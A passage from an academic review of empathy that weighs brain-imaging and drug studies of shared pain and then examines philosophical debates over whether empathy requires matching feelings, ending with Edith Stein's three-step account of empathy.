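Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, reached the opposite result with a much larger group. They scanned 238 people who looked at pictures of injured limbs and faces in pain, and at harmless versions of both, without having to rate anything. A single pattern of brain activity distinguished the painful pictures from the harmless ones with 91% accuracy. In scans of different people who had felt painful heat, the same pattern distinguished strong heat from weak heat with 94% accuracy. Activity in the middle part of the insula alone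 was enough for 88%. But the pattern distinguished upsetting pictures that showed no pain from neutral ones with only 59% accuracy, slightly better than chance.

A pattern built from other people's pain thus predicted how much pain people felt themselves. Krishnan's group had not found this, and the two groups' patterns for observed pain are almost uncorrelated (0.04). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain the difference, since their volunteers only had to look at the injuries, while Krishnan's had to decide how much the injuries would hurt. That seems plausible, because deciding takes more thought than looking.

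These are the best results so far for a simulation theorist, but they still concern brain activity rather than feeling. Stronger heat is also harder to ignore, so testing the pattern with loud noises or painless vibrations would help show whether it tracks pain or attention. In a separate group of 38 people, viewers of the pictures of injured limbs rated their own pain at about 6 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 9 (extreme). The pattern separates painful pictures from harmless ones, but this doesn't show that a viewer who scores higher on the pattern feels more pain.

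Zhou and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that found similar patterns of activity in the left anterior insula for felt and observed pain. Disgust and unfair treatment produced this pattern too, so the two pains may share only their unpleasantness there. If shared unpleasantness were enough for the isomorphism condition, the nurse who feels sorry for the boy might meet it too, since pity can be unpleasant. The condition would then no longer separate empathy from sympathy.

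### Dulling one's own pain

Scans show which brain activity accompanies a feeling, but not whether one depends on the other. Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and their colleagues in Vienna therefore tested whether reducing people's own pain also reduced their empathy. In experiments published in 2015, they gave volunteers a placebo and led them to believe it was a strong painkiller. Compared with people who had received no pill, these volunteers rated shocks given to another person as less painful for that person and less unpleasant to witness. They also showed less activity in the left anterior insula and part of the cingulate. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, prevented the effect.

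This is better evidence than overlap, because the researchers changed people's own pain and observed the effect on their responses to another person's. But people may judge others' pain by their own. Someone who has just found a shock mild will probably guess that it is mild for the next person too. The volunteers knew that the other person had taken no pill, but they may not have fully allowed for this. Their judgements would then depend on their own earlier pain even if they felt nothing while watching. This explains the ratings of the other person's pain well, but it explains the unpleasantness of witnessing that pain less well.

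*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) reports the same group's test of whether the effect is specific to one part of the body. A medical student posing as a doctor rubbed a fake anaesthetic gel on each volunteer's right hand. The experimenters then secretly lowered the shocks to that hand so that the gel seemed to work. They kept the 45 people for whom it did seem to work and showed them pictures of other people's hands in painful situations. If people share the sensory side of pain, these volunteers should have responded less to injured right hands than to injured left ones. They did not, and the anterior insula responded more to the right hands. Exploratory analyses suggested that the gel had reduced empathy in general.

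This result fits de Vignemont and Jacob's view that empathetic pain has no particular location in the body. It is also some evidence against Michael and Fardo's suggestion that empathy involves the sensory quality of pain as much as its unpleasantness, though other experiments have found sensory activity.

Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to remove the influence of people's beliefs. They gave 35 volunteers naltrexone in one session and an inactive pill in the other, and told them that both pills would improve the brain scans. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. Naltrexone blocks the body's natural painkillers, so Braunstein and colleagues expected it to make the shocks hurt more and to increase empathy. Instead, the volunteers rated their own pain lower on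 naltrexone and found it less unpleasant to see somebody else in pain. Their ratings of how much pain the other person felt did not change significantly. A technical problem made the scans from this task unusable.

Braunstein and colleagues take the matching changes as evidence that felt pain and empathy for pain depend partly on the same opioid mechanism. Both ratings moved in the same direction, which supports their view, but the effects were small and the direction was opposite to the one expected. They argue that naltrexone can't have dulled every experience, because the ratings of the other person's pain would then have fallen too. But those ratings are judgements about someone else. A drug that made all of a participant's own unpleasant feelings milder could leave those judgements unchanged and produce the same results.

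If the result holds up, it suggests that how bad observers feel can change without much change in how much pain they ascribe. That would count against the view that we work out the strength of another's pain from the strength of our own response. De Vignemont and Jacob could accept it more easily, since they allow that people can ascribe pain without sharing it. Braunstein and colleagues also note that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and still need independent replication, though another group has reported similar findings with the painkiller acetaminophen.

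### People who say it hurts

If vicarious pain is a feeling, it makes sense to compare people who report it with people who don't. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, recruited 40 students who say they feel pain when they see someone hurt and 25 who say they don't. The students received shocks or saw signals that the experimenter was receiving them, though she never did. Students who don't report vicarious pain tended to rate their own shocks as worse than the experimenter's at the same signalled level. This tendency was weaker or reversed in those who do.

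Li and colleagues also trained a program to tell from activity in the pain areas whether a shock was for the student or the experimenter. The program made more mistakes with students who report vicarious pain, which suggests that their brains respond more similarly to the two kinds of shock. This is a rare case in which people who report a more similar feeling also show more similar brain activity.

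Other results from the experiment are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues trained a program to detect whether the experimenter was in pain. It did no better than chance at this, but it did better than chance at detecting whether the students themselves were in pain. The usual analysis showed no response to the experimenter's pain outside the visual areas, although the method closely resembled Singer's. One difference is that Singer's volunteers saw signals about their partners, whereas the students had not known the experimenter before the study.

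But only a minority of people report vicarious pain. If the isomorphism condition requires a feeling that the empathizer would recognize as pain, most people never empathize with pain. De Vignemont and Jacob could reply that the feeling is too faint to notice or that people don't think of it as pain, but then they can't use people's reports as evidence of the feeling.

Brain activity can't easily show whether someone shares another person's feeling. *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses* (2026) describes 54 people in whom felt and observed pain produced similar patterns in the anterior insula and the cingulate, but the lonelier ones felt less empathic. A person's brain can therefore respond similarly to her own pain and someone else's without her feeling that she shares much of the other person's pain.

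## A grieving parent and a sad friend: whether the two feelings must match

Philosophers have mostly used examples to examine how alike two feelings must be before one person counts as empathizing with another. Even a perfect brain scan would not settle this question. One of the most discussed examples comes from Scheler. A father and mother stand beside the body of their child, and a friend of the family walks up to them. The parents feel the same despair about the same death. The friend understands their despair but does not feel it himself.

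Scheler calls what the parents do emotional sharing, and Zahavi uses the example to distinguish it from empathy. The parents' sorrow is about the child, whereas the friend's state is about their sorrow. His state therefore differs from theirs in both how it feels and its intentional object. If he is empathizing with them, the isomorphism condition is false.

Jacob replied in 2011 that the states are similar, because the friend has in mind the parents' grief, which is about the child's death, and so has the death in mind too. Jacob concluded that the direct-perception account also requires some similarity between empathizer and target, although its defenders deny it.

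Zahavi answers that we can recognize someone's grief without knowing what it is about. If you pass a stranger sobbing on a bench, you don't know whom or what she has lost, so you are not thinking about the object of her grief. He also argues that Jacob's standard of similarity is too low. People who feel sorry for the parents are usually also thinking about the child's death, so most cases of sympathy would meet the similarity condition, which de Vignemont and Jacob introduced to exclude sympathy.

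This second answer seems decisive, and Zahavi could have extended it. By Jacob's standard, even the most detached mindreading would resemble the state it is about. For example, a doctor who believes that her patient is afraid of spiders is thinking about spiders, but her belief is nothing like a fear of spiders.

But Jacob may not have needed to reply. Zahavi mentions in a footnote that he had originally presented the friend as more likely to be sympathizing than empathizing. He finds it ironic that Jacob, by arguing that the friend's sadness is similar to the parents' grief, undermined his own way of distinguishing sympathy from empathy. If the friend is only sympathizing, his state need not match the parents' grief, so the example does not count against the isomorphism condition. It counts against the condition only if "empathy" covers the friend's awareness of their grief, as Zahavi uses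 the word, unlike de Vignemont and Jacob.

### Sad for a sad friend

In another of Zahavi's examples, a man sees that his friend is afraid and feels sad for him. Both sides call this sympathy. Now suppose a woman sees that her friend is sad and feels sad for her. The two women have the same type of feeling, and the other four conditions probably hold too, so de Vignemont and Jacob would have to call this empathy. Zahavi finds that odd, because the man and the woman are both sad about a friend's trouble, and it is hard to believe that sympathy turns into empathy just because the friend has a different emotion.

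De Vignemont and Jacob, who treat sympathy as a distinct emotion, could reply that the woman who feels "sad for" her friend may just feel sorry for her, which is a different emotion from the sadness of having had bad news. The similarity condition would then fail in both examples, and both would be sympathy, as Zahavi thinks they are.

This reply works except when people feel sorry for themselves. A man who has lost his job might sit at home full of self-pity, and a friend who sees his misery might pity him. They would then have the same type of emotion about the same person. She knows how he feels and cares about it, so this looks like an ordinary case of sympathy, but it is hard to find any relevant respect in which her feeling differs from his. De Vignemont and Jacob could say that self-pity and pity for others are different emotions, but they would then need to explain how finely to sort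 emotions before comparing them.

They could also appeal to their revised ascription condition, since the woman's own sadness is not how she learns that her friend is sad. But if the condition is read strictly enough to exclude her, it also excludes the mother of the boy who gets an injection, who seems to know that he is in pain before she feels anything.

### Anger met with fear, and anger met with anger

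People often react to an emotion with a different one. Zahavi considers someone who sees that another person is angry and becomes afraid. Under the five-condition scheme, this is neither empathy nor contagion, because the feelings don't match. It isn't sympathy either, since frightened people are not usually concerned about the person who frightens them. That leaves detached mindreading, which also includes inferring from someone's request for aspirin that he is in pain. Zahavi doubts that seeing anger in a face belongs in the same category as that inference.

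He may be right about this, but the example does not show that empathy can occur without matching feelings. In *Simulation, projection and empathy*, Zahavi treats fear of a furious neighbour as a result of understanding the neighbour's anger, so even on his account the fear is not part of empathy. De Vignemont and Jacob can accept this. They deny that people must respond to an emotion in one standard way, and they see no reason to expect the same response to anger as to fear or disgust. They could also divide mindreading into seeing and inferring without changing their definition of empathy.

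Dullstein's *Direct perception and simulation* attributes a different example to Zahavi, in which a person realizes that her friend is angry and gets angry in turn. The two feelings match, but the person still does not seem to empathize. This is the opposite of the difficulty with Zahavi's frightened onlooker, who lacks the similarity that empathy is supposed to require. The anger example therefore belongs with the example of the sad friend, and Dullstein gives the same reply to both.

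### The exam and the teacher

Dullstein replies that the feelings are not similar enough, because they have different objects. If the friend is sad about a bad exam result, the woman who is sad for her is sad about her friend, not the exam. Similarly, a friend may be angry with the teacher who marked the exam, while the person who gets angry in turn is angry with the friend. Dullstein says that empathizing in de Vignemont and Jacob's sense means imagining the friend's sadness about the mark and feeling somewhat sad about the mark too.

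She concedes that de Vignemont and Jacob do not explicitly distinguish the cases this way, but she thinks the distinction fits their account well. Some of what they write supports her. They say that the content of a vicarious experience, as well as its character, depends on the content of the emotion that causes it, and they describe the mother as imagining her son's distress from his perspective.

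Other passages count against her reading:

- The mother's pain is her way of representing her son's pain. The boy's own pain is not about his pain, so the two states do not have the same object.
- De Vignemont and Jacob leave open whether ordinary pain represents anything. If it does not, the boy's pain has no object for his mother to share. Dullstein mentions this difficulty herself.
- De Vignemont and Jacob hold that contagion meets the similarity condition, even in a panicking crowd where people don't know what the others are afraid of. So the condition can't require a shared object.

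The crowd case seems the most serious. Dullstein could answer that empathy requires more similarity than contagion does, but de Vignemont and Jacob apply the same similarity condition to both and distinguish them in other ways. Her proposal is therefore better understood as an improvement to their account than as an interpretation of it.

The proposal also conflicts with Jacob's reply about the grieving parents. Dullstein cites that reply as support because Jacob seems to assume that empathizer and target must be directed at the same thing. But on his account, the visitor shares the parents' object merely by thinking of their grief. By that standard, the woman who is sad about her friend's sadness also shares its object, the exam. A defender of the isomorphism condition can use Dullstein's strict standard to exclude this woman or Jacob's loose one to include the visitor, but not both.

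Even the strict standard may not exclude all sympathy. Someone who says "I'm sorry you failed your exam" and means it is sad about the result because it is bad for her friend, who is sad about it too. Insisting that the object of her sadness must be the friend would be artificial. So sympathy can also have the same object as the target's emotion.

### Sharing the object instead of the feeling

Michael and Fardo point out that, for Goldie and Gallagher, the empathizer must share an intentional object with the target but doesn't have to share an inner feeling. The philosopher Nancy Snow requires both.

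The angry woman from the manager's office shows why the object of a feeling might matter. If her colleague listens to her story and becomes indignant at the manager, he seems to be with her in a way he would not be if he only became irritable or felt sorry for her. Harrelson (2020), in *Intention and empathy*, uses almost the same example to argue that some empathy is directed at the object of the other person's concern. He adds a case in which the feelings match but have different objects. You tell me that you are sad because your spouse is in hospital, and I reply that I am sad too, because a journal has rejected my paper. You would hardly call this empathy, even if your sadness had caused mine.

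However, a shared object is not enough for empathy. A rival who gloats over the friend's exam result is thinking about the same result she is. Goldie and Gallagher can exclude him by requiring an empathizer to engage with the other person's experience, but then this engagement explains much of what the shared object was supposed to explain.

Adding a matching feeling still isn't enough for empathy. Football fans who groan at the same missed penalty, like Scheler's grieving parents, have the same feeling about the same event without necessarily empathizing with each other. Harrelson concludes that the empathizer's feeling must also depend on the other person. Someone who is sad about a death because of what it means for a friend gives the friend a priority that another mourner does not give. The requirement is reasonable, but sympathy seems to meet it too.

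Goldie and Gallagher's view fits one part of ordinary experience better than de Vignemont and Jacob's does. People who want empathy often want someone to see why they are upset, and would not be satisfied by a listener who caught their mood without understanding the reason. But some moods, such as a friend's general gloom, have no particular object. Anyone who holds that empathy requires a shared object must then say either that nobody can empathize with the friend or that something else can take the object's place.

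Michael and Fardo suspect that behavioural experiments would be especially useful for finding out whether two people's feelings have the same object, because the brain activity behind different thoughts may differ only subtly and vary a good deal from person to person. A scan would therefore have trouble distinguishing sadness about an exam from sadness about a friend.

Harrelson has a more general reason for not requiring matching brain activity. Babies cry when they hear other babies cry, and that response may well involve close neural matching. He sees far too little evidence to conclude that the same is true when an adult considers what it is like to be a victim of racism. Some matching in the brain could still be a necessary first step towards this more complicated kind of empathy, a possibility he credits to a referee.

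### A nervous parent and an unconcerned child

Harrelson also rejects the requirement that the feelings match. In his main counterexample, a mother is nervous on behalf of her son on his first day of school. The boy is not nervous, because he has no idea how hard school can be. Harrelson sets aside parents who worry about how their child's performance will reflect on them. This mother is nervous about what her son will experience, and Harrelson calls her response surrogate empathy.

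Harrelson takes the idea from Hoffman, who required only that the empathizer's feeling suit the other person's situation. He expects many readers to deny that his example is empathy, and answers that we empathize with people and not with their momentary states, so what we know of someone's past and likely future can matter more than what she feels now.

This answer is not very convincing. If a woman is relieved that her marriage is over, and a friend weeps for her because divorce is sad, she may well complain that the friend doesn't understand her. If Harrelson replies that weeping is inappropriate given what her marriage was like, he must explain why her lack of sadness shows something about her situation, whereas the boy's lack of nerves shows only that he doesn't know what to expect. Even if that is true of the boy, it seems more natural to say that his mother is worried about him, and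 that a parent who empathized with him would notice how cheerful he was.

Another of Harrelson's examples is harder to reconcile with the view that the two feelings must match. A student of colour tells her class how she first realized that other people saw her in terms of race. A classmate had invited her to a party and then withdrawn the invitation, because the classmate's parents did not want African American people in their house. The instructor, a middle-aged white man, tries to empathize. Harrelson thinks he can succeed without matching her experience if he has learned enough about racism and keeps facts about his own life out of what he imagines, although he will never keep them out completely.

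The example leaves open which feeling the instructor would have to match. The student may have been bewildered and ashamed at the time and may tell the story calmly years later. De Vignemont and Jacob's conditions concern the target's current state, so an instructor who imagined her old shame would fail to match her present calm. Yet her shame is presumably what she wants the class to understand. A defender of matching could amend the condition to cover past feelings, which seems a modest change.

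Similarity between the two feelings still helps us judge how well the instructor has understood her, even if it is not part of what it means to try to understand her. If he imagined the mild annoyance of missing a party, we would say he had failed to grasp what happened to her, and the obvious reason is that she felt something much worse.

### Comparing the examples

The table shows whether the people in each pair have the same type of feeling and whether their feelings have the same object. An object counts as shared only if both feelings are directly about it, which rules out Jacob's looser standard. The table omits brain activity because the cases are imagined.

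| Example | Same type of feeling | Same object | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parents grieving for their child | yes | yes | emotional sharing |
| A friend who sees the parents' grief | no | no | empathy or sympathy |
| Sad for a frightened friend | no | no | sympathy |
| Sad for a friend who is sad about an exam | yes, unless feeling sorry is a separate emotion | no | sympathy, though the five conditions seem to make it empathy |
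| Sad about the exam with her | yes | yes | empathy |
| Afraid of an angry person | no | no | mindreading, then a reaction |
| Angry with a friend who is angry with her teacher | yes | no | a reaction, not empathy |
| Indignant at a colleague's manager, as she is | yes | yes | empathy |
| Sorry for a man who is sorry for himself | yes | yes | sympathy |
| Catching a crowd's panic without knowing the cause | yes | no | contagion |
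| Nervous for an unconcerned child | no | no | empathy for Harrelson, more naturally worry |
| Imagining a student's past exclusion | partly | yes | empathy |

De Vignemont and Jacob use the similarity condition to separate empathy from sympathy, but the condition fails to do so because some of the examples match in both respects without being empathy. The woman who is sad about the exam with her friend and the one who is sorry that her friend failed may both be sad about the same result. These examples don't refute de Vignemont and Jacob, who never said that similarity was sufficient for empathy.

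They seem to differ in the point of view from which each thinks about the exam, and Harrelson's own account helps explain this. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, who described imagining the field of Austerlitz as Napoleon saw it, "vaguely aware of my short stature". The word "my" does not refer to Williams. The philosopher David Velleman compared such imagining to a map with a "You are here" label, which gives you a position from which to read the map even though you are not on it yourself. In the same way, Harrelson says, an empathizer can think about an event from a position that she labels as someone else's, much as an actor says "I" and means his character.

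On this view, the woman who empathizes thinks of the exam from her friend's position, as if the result had spoiled her own plans, while the woman who sympathizes thinks of it from her own position, as something bad that has happened to her friend. The same difference separates the self-pitying man from the friend who pities him. Harrelson intends his account to replace the matching requirement, but it also explains why so many people find that requirement attractive. Someone who takes up her friend's position and knows enough about her will often feel something similar. If she gets the details wrong, her feeling may be quite different, though she can still see that her friend is sad.

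## Joy over a passed exam: Edith Stein's three steps of empathy

A century before Harrelson wrote about thinking from a position labeled as someone else's, Edith Stein described something very similar in her doctoral dissertation. She had come to Göttingen in 1913 to study with Husserl. He said in his lectures that people can experience an objective world only by coming to an understanding with one another, so they must already have some experience of other people. He borrowed Lipps's word *Einfühlung* for this experience but did not explain what it was, and Stein set out to do so. The introduction to the critical edition of her *Zum Problem der Einfühlung* (2008) recounts that Husserl accepted the topic on condition that she discuss Lipps, and that she soon found the two men meant quite different things by the word.

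The First World War interrupted Stein's dissertation. In 1915 she spent about five months nursing soldiers in a hospital for infectious diseases. When she returned to the dissertation, she put aside everything she had taken from books and began again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edith Stein*, she finished in the summer of 1916. Only part of the dissertation appeared in print in 1917. The rest is lost, including a history of earlier theories. According to Svenaeus (2017), *Edith Stein’s phenomenology of sensual and emotional empathy*, the lost material also included chapters on empathy in social life, ethics and aesthetics.

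Stein wanted to describe empathy, not to explain how it comes about. Imitation or association might help produce it, but someone who cites them still has to say what they produce. This point underlies her objection, which Jardine and Szanto report, that Lipps's theory of imitation explains contagion better than it explains knowledge of other minds.

### What is present and what is only re-presented

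Stein's description relies on Husserl's distinction between the primordial and the non-primordial. The taste of the soup I am eating is primordial because it is fully present to me. If I remember the taste tomorrow, it will be non-primordial because I will only be recalling it. The remembering itself will still be a present experience, and in that sense primordial. Stein thinks the same is true of empathy. My awareness of a friend's joy is an experience I am having now, but the joy is primordial only for her and, unlike the taste of the soup, never was primordial for me.

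A table in *Direct perception and simulation* sets out Stein's comparison of empathy with other mental acts. In the table, "content" means what the act is about, such as the taste or the joy. The rows for expectation, memory and imagination cover only acts about one's own mental states, because these are the closest to empathy.

| Act | Content is primordial | Act and content are simultaneous | Content is taken as real | Act and content have the same subject |
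|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Expectation | no | no | yes | yes |
| Memory | no | no | yes | yes |
| Imagination | no | yes | no | yes |
| Empathy | no | yes | yes | no |

Suppose I get my exam results on Friday. On Thursday I may look forward to my joy at passing, and on Saturday I may remember it. Both times I take the joy to be real, but it belongs to another day. I can also imagine how happy I would be if I passed, and then the joy seems present but I don't take it to be real. When I empathize with a friend who has passed, I take her joy to be both present and real, but it is hers.

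Dullstein concludes that, for Stein, imagining one's own experiences is a better model for empathy than perception is, even though empathy differs from perception in only one column of the table and from each of the other acts in two. Counting columns probably can't settle which is the better model. The "no" for perception in the last column means something different from the "no" for empathy, because a house I look at has no subject, whereas the joy belongs to my friend. The first column also matters more to Stein than the others, because it separates perception, which presents its object, from the acts that only re-present theirs.

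### From the friend's face to the exam and back

Stein first explains her three steps using sadness that someone reads in another person's face, and she brings in the exam a little later to distinguish empathy from other ways of being happy with a friend. Applied to the exam, the steps are as follows:

1. Emergence. A friend comes into the room beaming. Her joy appears in her face, and the empathizer is aware of it as an object, though only vaguely.
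2. Fulfilling explication. The empathizer tries to get clearer about the joy, and it draws her in. She no longer attends to the joy but to what it is about, the exam. Stein describes the empathizer as now being "at the subject's place".
3. Comprehensive objectification. The joy becomes an object for the empathizer again, but she now has a better understanding of it.

Dullstein calls this a process model of empathy. The word "fulfilling" comes from Husserl, for whom a thought about something is empty until an experience of the thing itself fulfils it. Someone who has only heard of a town has a rather empty idea of it, and a visit fills in the idea. The empathizer's first awareness of the joy is similarly thin, because she knows only that her friend is happy about something.

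Stein finds the same three steps in memory, expectation and imagination. In memory, for example, a holiday might come to mind, then you relive an afternoon on the beach, and then you look back on it and realize how happy you were. But empathy is less active than imagination. If you imagine your own joy, you are aware of making it up, whereas Stein describes the empathizer as following a joy that comes from someone else.

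It is less clear how the empathizer gets from the joy to the exam, because the friend's face doesn't show what she is happy about and she has to say it. Svenaeus therefore divides the example in two. Before the empathizer has taken in the words, she grasps that her friend is happy, which Svenaeus calls sensual empathy. Once she has understood the news, she feels her way into the joy as joy about the exam, which is emotional empathy. The division makes good sense of the example, but it means that the empathizer can turn towards the exam only after learning of it through communication, which Stein does not count as empathy.

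Svenaeus adds that the empathizer should find the reason for an emotion by following the emotion through rather than by drawing a conclusion. I empathize with a laughing woman if I follow her gaze to a stumbling clown, but not if I notice a sweepstake ticket beside her and conclude that she must have won.

Many cases lie between the clown and the ticket. Jardine describes a scene from Satyajit Ray's film *Pather Panchali* in which a man comes home after months away and shows his wife a sari he has bought for their daughter. She clutches it and weeps, and he realizes that the girl is dead. He could learn this from his wife's grief only by following it to what she was grieving over. Jardine admits that it is unclear how the man does this, and that deliberation or imagination may play a part. The man may well have drawn a conclusion from the sari, as one might from the sweepstake ticket, but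 it would be odd to deny for that reason that he empathizes with his wife.

### Stopping early

Stein says people often stop after the first or second step. Someone who sees a friend beaming across a crowded station may notice that she is happy and hurry on to the train. Jardine gives the example of a passer-by who sees a homeless person's miserable face merely as a beggar's, and only afterwards grasps the desperation in it.

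Svenaeus thinks people go on to the second step unless something prevents it, such as a competing feeling or an effort to resist. Anger often stops the process because it tends to provoke fear or more anger in others, whereas sadness tends to draw them in. A psychiatrist who isn't afraid of an angry patient may be able to follow the patient's anger further than most people would. Sometimes the empathizer lacks the relevant experience, and Stein mentions that children can't fully empathize with adults.

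It is also uncertain whether the second step ends when the third begins. Shum (2012), in *Edith Stein and the Problem of Empathy*, argues that it can't end completely. If the empathizer only remembered having followed her friend's joy, she would no longer be grasping a joy that her friend is feeling now. She must therefore be able to hold both perspectives at once, or at least switch between them. Stein doesn't say this, but it fits ordinary conversation, where someone listening to the story of the exam can be absorbed in the last question one moment and notice how delighted her friend looks the next.

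### Being happy about the exam oneself

Stein agrees with Lipps that the empathizer takes part inwardly in the other person's experience. But Lipps thinks that empathy is complete only when the empathizer has the feeling herself, so that she too is happy about the exam. Stein accepts that this can happen, but she denies that the resulting joy is empathy, because it has become primordial for the empathizer and is therefore her own joy about the exam.

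Stein has a good reason for the distinction, because my joy about the result doesn't in itself make me aware of my friend's joy. I could be just as happy if I had read the result on a noticeboard and never seen her face. I could also be happy because the two of us can now go on a trip together.

Svenaeus describes a variation that makes the point more clearly. My friend misreads the results and thinks she has failed, while I know she has passed. I can follow her disappointment and be delighted for her at the same time. On Lipps's view, my empathy would be complete only if I were disappointed about a failure that I know never happened. Lipps allows for interruptions, so he could reply that my knowledge interrupts the process. But I seem to understand her disappointment perfectly well without being disappointed myself, so it is hard to see what I have missed because of the interruption.

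Stein classifies my delight as sympathy, or fellow-feeling. As Svenaeus reads Stein, to sympathize I must have followed my friend's experience by empathizing with her, not just been pleased for her on hearing the news. This is narrower than the usual meaning of sympathy, which includes feeling sorry for earthquake victims we have never seen.

Stein also accuses Lipps of merging the empathizer with the target. In his best-known example, a spectator watches an acrobat on a tightrope. As Stein reads him, Lipps holds that a spectator who empathizes fully no longer distinguishes the acrobat's experience from her own. Stein replies that the two experiences remain distinct. The spectator must see the acrobat balancing before she can follow his movements, and even then she experiences them as his.

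Svenaeus warns that Stein may have misread Lipps on this point. If she read him correctly, her reply is convincing. A spectator can forget herself while she watches without believing that she is on the rope.

### Stein's later notes, and how perception corrects mistakes

In the printed text, Stein says that empathy does not have the character of outer perception, because another person's joy can never be primordial for the empathizer. The 2008 edition was the first to include the corrections she later made in her own copy. In one of them, she writes that the complex act of grasping the joy together with the smile "must arguably be called outer perception", since the smile appresents the joy. Appresentation is Husserl's term for the way something is given along with what is seen.

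Dullstein suspects Stein was trying to accommodate her supervisor. She points out that Stein hedges the claim and puts Husserl's terms in inverted commas each time. Jardine disagrees, arguing that when Stein contrasts empathy with perception, she always means the perception of material objects, and that she often stresses what the two have in common. He therefore sees no reason to think she would have rejected Husserl's view that perceiving other people is a distinct kind of perception.

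Jardine's explanation seems more likely. Stein worked as Husserl's assistant after finishing the dissertation and edited the manuscripts in which he developed this view, so she may have come to agree with him. Dullstein also observes that in another of the late notes Stein allows that the first and third steps could count as perception in Husserl's sense, but does not say this of the second. So whatever her motives, Stein seems to have thought that following the joy to the exam was not perception, even when she was most willing to use the term.

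Perception remains important during the second step because the empathizer can be wrong. She may assume that her friend is proud of the result when the friend is mainly relieved that the exam is over. Stein holds that the friend's gestures and words can confirm or correct the empathizer's understanding. If the friend laughs off a compliment on her marks and talks about how well she will sleep, the empathizer has good reason to reconsider.

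People often make such mistakes because they use themselves as the standard. Stein warns, in a passage that Shum quotes, that other people then become riddles to us, or "still worse, we remodel them into our image". An empathizer who has always been proud of her marks will tend to see pride in her friend. Looking harder at her friend's face may not help much, because pride and relief can both make a person beam. What the friend says and what the empathizer knows of her character will often help more.

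### What happens to the joy in the second step

Stein's interpreters broadly agree that in the second step the empathizer turns from her friend's joy to the exam, but they disagree about what happens to the joy. The empathizer has in some sense entered into her friend's happiness, but Stein insists that the joy is not primordial for the empathizer, so interpreters have to explain what kind of joy it is.

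Dullstein finds a form of the isomorphism condition here. On her reading, the empathizer relives her friend's joy with the same intentional object, and their states differ only in that the joy is primordial for the friend and not for the empathizer. Stein does write that the empathizer explains the other's experience "by living it after the other", and that in the ideal case the empathized joy has "the same content and only a different mode of givenness".

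Jardine thinks that the second of these remarks counts against Dullstein. Isomorphism requires two states that resemble each other, but Stein seems to describe a single state, the friend's joy, which the friend lives through and the empathizer grasps in another way. On his reading, the second step makes explicit what the joy is about and what it is like as part of the friend's life. The empathizer doesn't have to live through a joy herself, even in imagination. If she produced something similar to the friend's joy and assumed it matched, she would be imagining, not empathizing.

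Memory helps explain this. When I remember how happy I was last summer, I remember that happiness itself, although I am no longer happy in that way. I don't normally have a second happiness that resembles the first. Stein compares empathy with memory in this respect, so her text strongly supports Jardine's reading.

Mistakes are harder for Jardine to explain. If an empathizer thinks her friend is proud when the friend is relieved, what she has in mind can't be the friend's actual feeling. Jardine limits his claim to successful cases, but he then needs a criterion for success, and a defender of isomorphism will say that it is how closely the two states match. Jardine could answer that the empathizer's understanding only has to be accurate. A description of a cathedral can be accurate without resembling a cathedral, and a miserable person can accurately remember being happy.

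Shum defends resemblance in a different form. He argues that the second step gives the empathizer a semblance of her friend's joy, somewhat as a portrait gives a likeness of the sitter. She produces this semblance by imagining being her friend and, within that, imagining having the joy. This explains how she could be aware of the joy as her friend's even while absorbed in it. It also fits a passage in which Stein describes projecting oneself into another person's living body.

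Shum acknowledges that Stein never uses the idea of a semblance, and he presents his proposal as completing her account. Stein denies that the empathized joy is merely fantasized, because the friend's real joy guides the empathizer. Shum can accommodate this, since a sitter also guides the painter of a portrait. His proposal is harder to reconcile with the claim that the content is the same, because a portrait only resembles its sitter.

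Svenaeus thinks that the other readings leave out the role of feeling, which he says is present in all three steps and drives the process from one to the next. In the first step, the friend's joy stands out against whatever the empathizer is feeling, such as boredom or sadness. In the second, the empathizer has the same sort of feeling as her friend, but in what Svenaeus calls a con-original way, as a feeling that follows her friend's and belongs to her friend.

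His best evidence comes from Stein's account of bodily sensation. When I see a hand pressing on a table, she writes, my own hand moves into its place, "not in reality but 'as if'", and feels what the other hand feels, though not as its own sensation. This sounds much more like feeling than working out what someone else feels. It also explains why Stein writes that experiences draw the empathizer in, which would be a strange way to describe a purely intellectual interest in the exam.

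Svenaeus's reading still seems too strong for the first step. Stein says that I read the sadness in another person's face, but not that I must feel anything to do so. Svenaeus can point out that people are nearly always in some mood, but it doesn't follow that the mood helps them recognize the sadness. Stein also defines empathy as grasping other people's mental states of every kind, "be they sensations, feelings, or what not". If I follow a friend's reasoning as she adds up her marks, there may be no feeling for me to share. Jardine and Szanto go further and deny that the phenomenologists see empathy as an affective state at all.

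A sentence in Stein's discussion of Scheler complicates all of these readings. She writes that if I experience a feeling as someone else's, I have it "given twice: once primordially as my own", and once non-primordially as the other person's. This seems to require that the empathizer have the feeling herself, which would support Svenaeus's reading and count against Jardine's. But it is hard to reconcile with Stein's earlier statement that while I am living in another's joy, "I do not feel primordial joy". The earlier statement should probably be given more weight because it is part of her main description of empathy.

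Stein knew that her account of the second step was unusual and remarked that empathy does not fit into "the pigeonholes of psychology", but this doesn't tell us what a non-primordial joy feels like, if it feels like anything. The comparison with memory suggests that there may be no single answer. Someone who remembers an embarrassing speech can recall exactly what was embarrassing about it and feel calm, or she can wince again. The wince is a new, present feeling, and she can remember the speech accurately without it. Similarly, an empathizer may feel happy as her friend's joy directs her attention to the exam, but Stein's main description doesn't require this.

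## How Stein's steps are used to reconcile the two accounts

Whether or not the empathizer feels any joy while she follows her friend's joy to the exam, she has noticed by then that her friend is happy. Dullstein's reconciliation depends on this order. In *Direct perception and simulation*, she argues that Zahavi's account is about the noticing, and that de Vignemont and Jacob's is about something people may go on to do afterwards. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

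1. Zahavi uses "empathy" for our first awareness of what another person feels.
2. De Vignemont and Jacob use it for a richer understanding, which the empathizer gains by imagining the other person's feeling from the inside.
3. She can gain this richer understanding only if she is already aware of the feeling.
4. So the two accounts explain different things, and direct perception and simulation are not rival explanations of one thing.
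5. Stein describes a single process that begins with the first awareness and can go on to the richer understanding.
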